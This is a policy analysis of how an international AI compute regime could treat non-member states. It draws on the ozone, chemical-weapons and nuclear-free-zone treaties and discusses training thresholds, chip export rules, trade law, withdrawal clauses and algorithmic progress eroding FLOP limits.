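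The Montreal Protocol's original export ban applied only to developing countries that had joined. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains the less direct incentive for richer parties. The protocol capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 was counted as consuming 80. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so if the 20 tonnes went to a non-party, the exporter was counted as consuming all 100. This was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. A compute regime with a cap on chips could copy this rule by counting chips sold to outside states against the seller's allowance.

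According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries initially ratified the Montreal Protocol, including all the major producers, and ratification became universal in 2009. The OECD counted 163 members by 1997. It is less clear how much of this growth the trade bans caused. Commentators often credit them for the decision of South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, to join in 1992. China and India refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

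The import bans probably helped to bring exporters such as South Korea into the Montreal Protocol, though the largest holdouts also had to be paid. A more sceptical reading is that countries did only what suited them. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in CFC cuts in the late 1980s, which is consistent with countries acting without any cooperation. But the import ban started only in 1990, so this finding is weak evidence about the states that joined later.

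A ban on sales to outsiders would be harder to maintain under a compute regime than under the ozone treaty. Parties to that treaty wanted the trade in CFCs to end, so they gave up a shrinking market when they refused to sell to outsiders. Chip companies expect their market to grow, and they would like to sell to every state that a regime excludes.

### Chemicals, waste and wildlife

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, restricts sales to non-members according to how dangerous a chemical is. Schedule 1, the strictest of its three lists, covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Members have never been allowed to transfer these chemicals to non-members. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, including an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks. Members could sell these to a non-member whose government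 certified the end use until April 2000, when such sales became illegal. Members can still sell the widely traded chemicals in Schedule 3 to non-members with that certification.

These limits probably helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical companies told the Senate in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The companies had an interest in exaggerating the figure, but it gave senators a domestic reason to vote for an arms treaty. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have accepted the limits for a quarter of a century rather than join, so a state that thinks its security is at stake can apparently tolerate losing access to some chemicals.

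Other environmental treaties give non-parties more ways to keep trading. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, compares the ozone rules with those of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and argues that a climate agreement could use similar rules to draw in the United States. The Basel Convention bans trade in waste with non-parties, but lets a party trade with one under a separate agreement whose standards are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, trades waste with Canada and other parties under such agreements. Under CITES, a party may accept a non-party's paperwork if it is comparable to the treaty's own permits. The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopted no such trade rule, and the United States has since left it twice.

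### Thresholds in the proposed AI treaties

Most proposals for an AI treaty start from a training threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. The table's last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for the H200.

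| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | H200s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Ban | 1 (in about 29 days) |
| MIRI, lower threshold | 10^22 | Reporting, approval and monitoring | 3 |
| Bilge, lower threshold | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 29 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Developers need a licence | 290 |
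| MIRI, upper threshold | 10^24 | Ban | 290 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Safety evaluation before training continues | 2,900 |
| Bilge, upper threshold | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban | 7,200 |

The regime's compute threshold determines how many states count as outside powers. If the regime bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an outsider needs about 29,000 chips to defeat it, and few states have that many to spare. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, an outsider needs only about 290 chips, which a small country or a single company could own and satellites would probably miss. A lower threshold may be safer, but members would have to persuade far more governments to agree.

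Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whether each state enforces common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so states that stayed out would lose more trade as others joined. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. That supports the approach, although governments may choose those subjects because they are easier to agree on.

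### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft from MIRI, has the most detailed rules for non-members. The United States and China would jointly lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed. Members would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

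Sales of AI chips between members would have a "presumption of approval", while sales to non-members would have a "presumption of denial". Even members would need the Council's approval for each transfer of chipmaking machines, because the drafters worry that a state might join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips inside member states, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips, though the drafters suggest that members could end this too.

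If a state kept working towards superintelligence, a member could take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not it had joined. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are meant as a last resort after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, and the member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Members would promise one another not to retaliate against an action that met these rules, but a state that had not joined would have made no such promise.

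In an essay on states that refuse to sign, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how outsiders could weaken the coalition without building superintelligence themselves. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Researchers could move to non-member states, and companies there, free of safety rules, could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby against membership. The essay's main answer is to get non-members to join. States that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help. States that stay out would be cut off from new chips and raw materials while their existing chips wore out, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

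The coalition would put heavy pressure on a middle-sized state, but only if both the United States and China joined. If China stayed out, it could supply other outsiders with chips, and if the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack most of the chip designers. The essay cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that seek dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea from building its bomb.

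### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

A less drastic proposal would leave training legal but make access to chips depend on safety regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines an international agency that checks how each state regulates its largest training runs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. An excluded state could regain access by coming into compliance.

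The agreement would need only a few active participants, because the companies critical to making AI chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that these states would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no rules. Such a country could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

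Belfield also lists drawbacks to denying chips. It encourages smuggling and local chip industries, and it divides the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large buyers without strict AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly minor, but that is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips. Smuggling on that scale would give an excluded state much less reason to comply.

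### A coalition without the superpowers

Another plan starts with middle powers because it assumes that neither the United States nor China will move first. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research trigger which penalties, escalating from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could not retaliate against one member alone. In extreme cases they would recognise a right to use force in self-defence.

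The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Before then, a government could sign without bearing any of the burdens. As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, until each superpower feared that the other would join first and leave it isolated.

Whether that could work depends on who signs. A group with 20% of world output but no chip industry could close its markets to American AI services, which would hurt the United States but probably not enough to make it agree. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the group would control machines and chips that the United States cannot yet replace. Forethought, a research group, recommends that such countries use this leverage to secure access to American AI models by threatening to supply China instead. They could use it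 in the same way to demand that the United States promise to respect a compute regime, but they would have to want that promise more than they wanted the models.

### A promise short of membership

The nuclear-weapon-free zones have protocols for outside powers, but none of these proposals includes one. They mostly call for outsiders to join or lose access. That suits a worldwide cap on training better than a regional regime, whose members only need outsiders not to undermine it.

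Taiwan comes closest to an exception. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by their AI agreement and accept inspections. But their draft articles do not provide for this. Read literally, they would put Taiwan under the presumption of denial even though it makes most of the world's AI chips.

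Belfield's test is based on a state's conduct, so a non-member could in principle pass it, but elsewhere Belfield proposes withholding chips from any state that does not participate in the agency. Trager and colleagues would certify a state's rules, so a state could perhaps qualify without endorsing the whole project. Neither proposal explains how a state that had declined to join could apply.

The ozone treaty explains why an outside power would agree. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the non-party is "in full compliance" with the phase-out and the trade bans, and the non-party has submitted data to show this. The parties used this approach when they tightened the treaty. The Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, wrote in a note that non-parties could escape the new trade ban by reporting full compliance, with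 data, by 31 March 1993. Because the exemption also requires a non-party to observe the trade bans, an exempt state cannot buy from members and resell to states that ignore the rules.

A compute regime could adapt the paragraph like this:

> Members may sell listed chips to a non-party state if their annual meeting finds that the state has fulfilled the duties in the Protocol during the past year, including the duty on re-export, and has submitted records that show this.

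The clause would give an outside power the benefit in the payoff example without requiring it to join a body it dislikes. An American president could also use it without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In return, the power would have no vote at the meeting that judged it and would have to let eight smaller governments read its export records. China might well accept these terms to get chips it could not make. The United States does not need to buy chips from such a regime, so the clause would have to offer it something else.

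### Inducements other than chips

Access to customers is the one thing almost any group of states can offer. The eight neighbours make no chips, but they could bar foreign cloud companies from the region unless the companies' home governments accepted the duty on hosting. The offer would fail if American companies earned 2 a year there and expected to earn 10 from banned training. It would work better coming from a large market such as the European Union, whose AI Act already bars systems that break its rules.

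Payments can persuade states that would lose income by cooperating. A transit country might police re-exports if the members paid for its inspectors and compensated its ports. The ozone fund shows that this can work even with large countries, but it paid them to convert factories, and few governments would want to pay the United States or China not to sell chips. Payments also need to stop when a breach is discovered. In the example where access is worth 12, adding a yearly payment of 8 that stops when access does would raise the total at stake to 20 and lower the necessary p from 0.83 to 0.5.

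The United States and China can each offer the other its own restraint, which no other state can provide. An American company loses less from a ban on hosting runs that a region forbids if Chinese companies cannot take those customers. A protocol could therefore bind the two powers only once both had ratified it, and lapse for both if either broke it. But if either refused to ratify, the region would have no binding commitment from either power.

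The MIRI draft relies most on fear of the technology itself. It accepts that the United States and China were not worried enough in 2025 to stop, but expects that leaders who understood the danger would want a halt for their own sake. Undercutting the regime would then no longer be worth 10 to either power and might have negative value. But fear of a rival could lead a government to reject the regime. If it expected the rival to reach superintelligence within a few years, it might value unrestricted training at 100, and then no offer of chips or customers would be enough.

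### Pressing members one at a time

The United States can defeat a coalition of smaller states by making separate offers and threats to each. In 2025 the European Union, a far larger economy than any likely group of eight neighbours, agreed to discuss its technology controls as part of a tariff bargain with the United States. *The U.S.-EU trade agreement shields strategic sectors*, published by GIS Reports, lists cooperation on export controls among the terms. A hostile opinion article in the South China Morning Post called the deal a capitulation that makes Europe buy American AI chips and keep them from reaching China.

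Supporters of the middle-power plan acknowledge that their first version did not deal with this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and say that governments would need to believe deeply in the danger of superintelligence, because weaker motives would be easy to undermine. Heavy penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would make a cautious government less likely to join. The 20% thresholds protect early signatories from the costs of sanctions, but not from American pressure before the agreement takes effect.

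Sharing the economic losses from outside pressure seems more promising. The EU adopted a law in 2023 that lets it respond to economic coercion against one member state with EU-wide tariffs and other restrictions. Eight neighbours could commit to supporting each other on a smaller scale, for example by buying the goods that an outside power stopped importing from one of them. This would not deter Washington, but it could keep the poorest member from leaving because it lost a single export market.

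### When China needs the chips less

China's incentive to comply falls as its own chips improve. Treasury Secretary Bessent reported a shortage of Chinese orders for the H200. This may mean that access was already worth less than American officials had assumed, or that Beijing was accepting worse chips for now to build up its own industry. Either way, threatening to cut off H200s would do little to make China comply.

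Belfield and the MIRI team reply that China will find it very hard to catch up, because the supply chain took decades to build and a few companies dominate each step. Bessent's guess that Chinese chipmakers were many years behind supports this view. But a Chinese chip could reduce the value of access from 30 to 12 without matching Nvidia's best, as long as it was good enough, and available in large enough numbers, for most of what Chinese developers want to do.

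The members could offer China technology it still lacks. Chipmaking machines would probably interest Beijing more than finished chips, but they would also help China become independent sooner, which is why MIRI's draft restricts them so tightly. Restraint by the United States would remain valuable to China however good Chinese chips became, but a regional regime cannot offer it on America's behalf.

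### Clubs that harden into blocs

Excluding outsiders gives them a reason to build a rival group. China described the San Francisco Declaration as a closed circle, and a state that expects permanent exclusion has good reason to invest in its own chips and supply others in the same position. If enough states bought from the rival group, access to the members' chips would become less valuable for everyone. The middle powers might then have to choose between two suppliers, each with its own conditions.

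Belfield replies that the American controls already shut China out, whereas a conditional agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That is a fair point if China could meet the condition. The ozone treaty began with a minority of states and became universal, partly because any government knew exactly what it had to do to trade again. A group that chooses its partners by political alignment offers China no such route, because China cannot qualify by changing its export licences.

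Even a conduct test can look like a pretext for rivalry if rivals write and judge it. The members could make it more credible by letting an independent technical body assess the evidence and applying the same test to friendly states. If the United Arab Emirates failed the test and still received chips, Beijing would reasonably conclude that its own compliance would make little difference.

### What trade law allows

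Many of these inducements discriminate between countries, which the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbid. A WTO member must normally give every other member the best treatment it gives anyone, and may not ban exports or imports of goods except in listed cases. Similar rules apply to services such as cloud computing, though they depend more on which service sectors each state has agreed to open. A regime that allowed chip sales to friendly states but not to China would need an exception.

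The obvious exception for members to invoke is the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It covers emergencies in international relations, trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action to carry out duties under the UN Charter. A Security Council resolution on chips would therefore make the members' case much stronger. Without one, a group of neighbours would have to argue that an ordinary commercial data centre abroad was part of an emergency. WTO panels do not always accept such claims. In December 2022 they rejected the American argument that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

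The practical risk is smaller than the legal one. The United States appealed the steel rulings to a body that has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect. China complained about the American chip controls in the same month as those rulings, and no decision seems to have followed. A small state would still run a risk, because a powerful trading partner could cite a breach of WTO rules as grounds for retaliation.

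Members could also use the exceptions for protecting life, health and natural resources, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. The United States once banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It lost a WTO case in 1998, partly because it had pressed other governments to adopt essentially its own programme. It won in 2001, after it began to accept different programmes that were comparably effective. These rulings favour a clause like the ozone exemption, which gives an outsider that behaves like a member the same treatment as a member. No government ever challenged the ozone treaty's trade bans at the WTO.

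### Promises made under threat

A treaty is valid even if a state signed it under economic pressure. When governments negotiated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, nineteen states from Africa, Asia and Latin America proposed that economic or political pressure should void a treaty. They withdrew the proposal after Western governments objected, and the conference instead issued a declaration condemning such pressure. An outside power that accepted a compute protocol to escape sanctions would therefore be bound by it.

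Under Article 52 of the convention, however, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. If the members threatened to destroy the ninth state's data centres unless it ratified their protocol, its ratification would have no legal effect, and it could resume hosting banned runs as soon as the danger had passed. The same should apply to a written acceptance under Article 35, since that also rests on an agreement.

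MIRI's draft tries to avoid this result by describing strikes on AI projects as self-defence, which the Charter permits. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not regard a training run as an attack, however dangerous it was. Some states claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Even on that view, the members would need evidence that a particular run was about to cause enormous harm, and the draft says nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

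A Security Council decision could make the threat lawful, and political support can matter when the law is less clear. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 while the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Russia helped negotiate the arrangement, and the Security Council endorsed it within two weeks. Governments have treated Syria as bound ever since, although a lawyer could have plausibly argued that its accession was void. Members of a compute regime could not count on similar support if the state they threatened, or its closest ally, had a veto.

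## What makes an undertaking last

A formal treaty commitment is not always more durable than an informal one. Syria has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2013, yet investigators from the United Nations and the convention's own agency held its government responsible for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. France has kept a promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests that its president made at a press conference.

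Legal durability is how hard it is for a state to leave an undertaking lawfully. Practical durability is whether the state keeps its promise when doing so means giving something up. Syria's undertaking was durable in law but not in practice. Drafters have a lot of control over legal durability because they write the exit clause. Practical durability depends more on what the state wants, and there is less evidence about it because few outside powers have ever had a strong reason to break a promise to a zone.

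### Leaving with notice

In every zone, the protocol on the non-use of nuclear weapons lasts indefinitely but lets a nuclear power leave. Under the Centre for International Law's *1986 Protocol 2 to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1986), a power may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and describe those events, but nobody else has to agree with the description. The Centre's *1996 Protocol I to the Pelindaba Treaty* (1996) and *1995 Protocol to the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995) use almost the same wording but require twelve months' notice.

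The Latin American withdrawal clause is the loosest. In the text published by Argentina and Brazil's nuclear accounting agency (ABACC, 2016), a party may leave over circumstances that "have arisen or may arise", so it can withdraw over something it only fears will happen.

| Protocol | Notice | Must the power give reasons? | If members amend their treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, Additional Protocol II | 3 months | No | No rule |
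| Rarotonga, Protocol 2 | 3 months | Yes | The power may accept the change |
| Bangkok, Protocol | 12 months | Yes | The power must say whether it accepts |
| Pelindaba, Protocol I | 12 months | Yes | The power must say whether it accepts |
| Central Asia, Protocol | 12 months | Yes | The power must say whether it accepts |

Britain tried to shorten one of these periods. In a statement reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol to the Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia* (2015), it reserved a right to leave on three months' notice if the spread of chemical or biological weapons made that necessary. Britain called the statement interpretive, but cutting the notice period from twelve months to three is hard to describe as interpretation.

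No nuclear power appears to have used any of these exits. Peace and Health Blog's *20 years old the Semey treaty* (2026) still lists four ratifications of the Central Asian treaty's protocol. North Korea made the best-known use of a similar clause. In March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments still disagree about whether it left lawfully.

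Three months' notice is very short for compute. With 29,000 H200s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 100 days. An outside power could give notice, install the chips while it waited, start the run the day its obligations ended and have a finished model within seven months of giving notice. A year's notice would give members time to find other suppliers or change their own rules. Members could also ask that chips a state imported while it was bound stay under the hosting limit after it leaves.

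### Treaties without an exit clause

Leaving out a withdrawal clause makes an undertaking harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil rights in 1997. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that withdrawal would need the consent of every other party, and the UN still lists North Korea as a party.

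An outside power's lawyers would notice the omission, though, and would probably advise their government to reserve a right to withdraw when ratifying, or to stay out. A withdrawal clause with a long notice period and a duty to explain is less strict but much easier to obtain.

### When another party cheats

A state can also suspend a treaty, without leaving it, after another party commits a "material breach". Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines this as repudiating the treaty without a legal ground, or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In most treaties with many parties, a state acting alone can suspend its duties only towards the offender, and only if the breach specially affects it. But if one breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may suspend all its duties towards all parties. Disarmament treaties are the standard example.

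A compute protocol that bound both the United States and China would probably fall under this broader rule. If a Chinese ministry licensed the hosting of a banned run, the United States could suspend its own duties, and the region would lose both countries' promises because of one breach. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in a similar way. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the charge and suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended that August.

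Article 60 doesn't cover a breach by a zone member, because the member is not a party to the protocol, but Britain's statement on the Central Asian zone does. Under the statement, Britain will not be bound by its promise not to use nuclear weapons "if any Party to the Treaty" is in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations. Read literally, this means that if Kazakhstan let Russia station a warhead on Kazakh territory, Britain would no longer be bound by its promise to Tajikistan, even if Tajikistan had complied with the treaty.

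Drafters can replace these rules with their own, since the treaty's provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. A compute protocol could let a party suspend only the duty that corresponds to the one breached, only towards the state at fault, and only after a technical panel has examined the evidence. If China were at fault, the United States could then stop policing American cloud companies on China's behalf while still respecting the region's limits.

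### When circumstances change

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after environmental protests, and on 19 May 1992 it announced that it was terminating the treaty. It argued that socialism had collapsed, that the project no longer made economic sense and that scientists now knew more about the environmental damage.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sets the test for leaving a treaty because circumstances have changed. A state must show that the change was unforeseen, that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms what it still has to do. It can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had not met this test for ending its 1977 treaty. The court held that the political and economic conditions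 of 1977 were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that better environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. It also counted against Hungary that the treaty had clauses letting the two governments adapt the project as they learned more.

Courts rarely accept changed circumstances as a reason to suspend or end a treaty, because almost any government that regrets a treaty can point to some change. One exception came in 1998, when the European Court of Justice let the European Community suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there.

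An outside power could hardly claim that better algorithms took it by surprise, since anyone negotiating a FLOP limit today knows they are coming. A review clause would weaken the claim further, as the adaptation clauses in the 1977 treaty weakened Hungary's. The court ruled that the treaty was still in force, but Hungary never built its dam at Nagymaros.

### Law at home

A promise is harder to drop if the government has to change its own law first. In the United States this protection is weak for treaties themselves. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but doesn't mention ending one. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. Later presidents withdrew on their own authority from the treaties on missile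 defences, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights (Open Skies).

Congress tried to slow any US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty with a 2019 law requiring the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without that warning. A later law bars a president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

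An ordinary statute that carries out the promise would probably last longer. If Congress made it an offence for an American cloud company to host training that a listed region forbids, that law would stay in force even if a president left the protocol the next year. Prosecutors might ignore it, but a company's lawyers would be more reluctant to, because the next administration could enforce it.

Two small countries have used domestic law to make nuclear bans last. Mongolia's 2000 law bans the stationing and transit of nuclear weapons, and according to Samuel and colleagues it applies to individuals, companies and foreign actors as well as the state. New Zealand passed a statute in 1987 banning nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its waters. The United States had already suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand over the policy, but the ban remains in force. However, both laws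 protect the country that passed them, and American or Chinese voters would have much less reason to defend a limit that protects someone else's region.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes entrenching treaty commitments by technical means. A state would deploy AI agents that follow its instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. An agent processing export licences would refuse to issue a forbidden one even if a minister ordered it. This could reduce secret cheating if other states could verify how the agents work, but the paper treats verification as an open technical question. It focuses on agents deployed by states and sets aside those of private companies, which own most of the chips. A government determined to cheat could also assign the task to a person instead of an agent.

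### Nuclear depth charges in the Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Some of the British ships that sailed south carried nuclear depth charges, which the navy kept aboard for use against Soviet submarines. According to British files opened decades later, there were 31. Crews moved weapons off smaller ships during the voyage, which left nearly all of them on the aircraft carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. That April, a defence minister told Parliament there was no question of using nuclear weapons in the dispute. The government first confirmed in 2003 that some of the ships had carried them.

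Britain had ratified both Tlatelolco protocols. It used no nuclear weapon, and its promise not to use one did not protect Argentina, which had signed the treaty in 1967 but ratified it only in 1994. Protocol I also required Britain to keep nuclear weapons out of the Falklands, including their territorial sea. Britain complied if the ships carrying the weapons stayed outside those waters, as London says they did. The treaty also describes a much larger zone reaching far into the Atlantic, but this boundary was to apply only after every state in the region and every relevant outside power had ratified, which had not happened by 1982.

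Britain therefore probably did not breach the treaty. That conclusion depends on where the ships went, and the only account of that comes from the British government. For two decades, the region had no official confirmation that the ships had carried nuclear weapons at all. If Britain's account is right, the promise does seem to have affected where it sent the weapons. But the promise was never seriously tested, because Britain won the war with conventional weapons.

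Members of a compute regime should expect the same problem with military data centres. Without some form of inspection, they could not tell whether an outside power was keeping its promise, even after twenty years.

### The AUKUS submarines

During the war Argentina also complained about Britain's nuclear-powered submarines, one of which sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*. The complaint was legally weak because Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons but not naval reactors. The same issue arose in the South Pacific in 2021, when Australia agreed to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States.

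Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone. Under NTI's *South Pacific Nuclear-Free Zone (Treaty of Rarotonga)* (1985), members give up any "nuclear explosive device". A submarine's reactor is not such a device, because it releases energy slowly to turn a propeller. Members can also decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships. The three governments say the programme is consistent with the treaty, and based on the text they are very likely right.

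Many people in the region still object. Samuel and colleagues found that Pacific and Southeast Asian officials often argue about the treaties' "spirit", which for them includes the history of nuclear testing and suspicion of military competition between great powers. The report treats these objections as a problem of perception and reassurance more than of law.

In the South Pacific, though, the word "spirit" has some legal weight. Under Article 13 of the Rarotonga treaty, a member may withdraw only after another member violates a provision essential to the treaty's objectives "or of the spirit of the Treaty". The grammar is unclear, but the clause could be read to mean that violating the spirit alone is enough. If Samoa, say, decided that the submarines were such a violation, it could claim a right to leave after twelve months. Threatening to leave would not put much pressure on others,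 however, because Samoa would lose the nuclear powers' promises, which cover only members. Britain also has a stake, because it has promised not to contribute to a member's violation of the treaty.

A similar quarrel could easily arise over compute. An American company might build an enormous data centre in one of the eight neighbours to run existing models for customers. This would break no rule, because the neighbours ban only large training runs. But the data centre could switch to training within days, and the other seven governments would reasonably feel that the ban had lost much of its purpose. Samuel and colleagues recommend that outside powers talk to regional bodies before positions harden and offer more transparency than the treaty requires. For the data centre, that could mean letting inspectors see its logs.

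### Agencies, commissions and rotating chairs

Someone has to notice such problems and raise them. Samuel and colleagues conclude that a zone needs at least five things: a recognisable focal point, regular meetings, a way to preserve institutional memory, some ability to deal with outsiders, and a link between the treaty and everyday work on safeguards and peaceful nuclear technology. The following comparison is inferred from their findings, as they do not score the zones themselves.

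| Requirement | OPANAL (Latin America) | AFCONE (Africa) | ASEAN (Southeast Asia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point | Permanent agency | Commission that many member governments barely know | Foreign ministers, under a chair that changes yearly |
| Regular meetings | Yes, and any member can raise a concern | Yes, but reporting is uneven | Yearly |
| Memory | Permanent secretariat | Young and short of staff | Plans of action continue, but protocol talks lose momentum |
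| Dealing with outsiders | Long-running talks on the powers' declarations | No settled procedure | Depends on the chair, with help from Thailand |
| Link to everyday work | Strong | Broad mandate, few resources | Strong |

The African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE) is an example of an institution that cannot do everything its treaty promises. It set up its secretariat only in 2015, and officials told Samuel and colleagues that it began collecting information systematically around 2022. Reports come from foreign ministries, regulators, science ministries and even universities, so they are hard to compare. The commission also has no established way to raise with the states concerned a question like the American base on Diego Garcia.

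ASEAN has plenty of staff and meetings, but its chair has only one year to pursue the nuclear protocol alongside everything else on the agenda. Central Asia has no permanent body, and officials there said they had trouble even finding and checking documents their governments had already signed.

OPANAL is the best of these models, though it has little formal power over outsiders. Under Article 21 of the treaty, its General Conference can report only members' violations to the UN Security Council. Disputes go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. OPANAL did not uncover the depth charges in 1982, and decades of talks have not persuaded the nuclear powers to withdraw their declarations.

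Most of the officials behind these findings have a stake in the zones, and the British government paid for the study. The study is more convincing about how neighbours deal with each other than about whether outside powers keep their commitments. A compute regime would need a competent agency in any case, because its rules would need attention far more often than a ban on warheads does.

### A limit that goes out of date

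A compute limit weakens every year as training becomes more efficient, whereas a nuclear promise, such as the one the powers made in 1967 not to use their warheads, covers much the same thing decades later.

Suppose an outside power promises not to host training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and algorithms need a third as much compute each year. After three years a developer can train the same model with

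10^25 × (1/3)^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The power can now lawfully host the model that the promise was meant to prevent, and could do so 27 times without any run reaching the limit. A run just under the limit would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train when the power signed.

The assumed rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI's researchers, who used more than 200 evaluations of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. Progress has probably been faster since then, so the last row of the table assumes a tenfold saving each year. The chip counts use the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for the H200.

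| Rate of improvement | FLOP for the same ability after three years | H200s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 490 |
| Halving every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 | 130 |
| To a third each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 110 |
| Halving every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^22 | 20 |
| To a tenth each year | 10^22 | 3 |

Averages like these can mislead, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a huge run may save little in a small one. But even the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range cuts the number of chips needed by more than four-fifths in three years. At the middle rate, the hardware would nearly fit in a shipping container, where satellites would not find it. The American threshold for rented compute would become outdated just as quickly. A data centre with 760 H200s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP but only about two weeks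 to perform 3.7 × 10^23.

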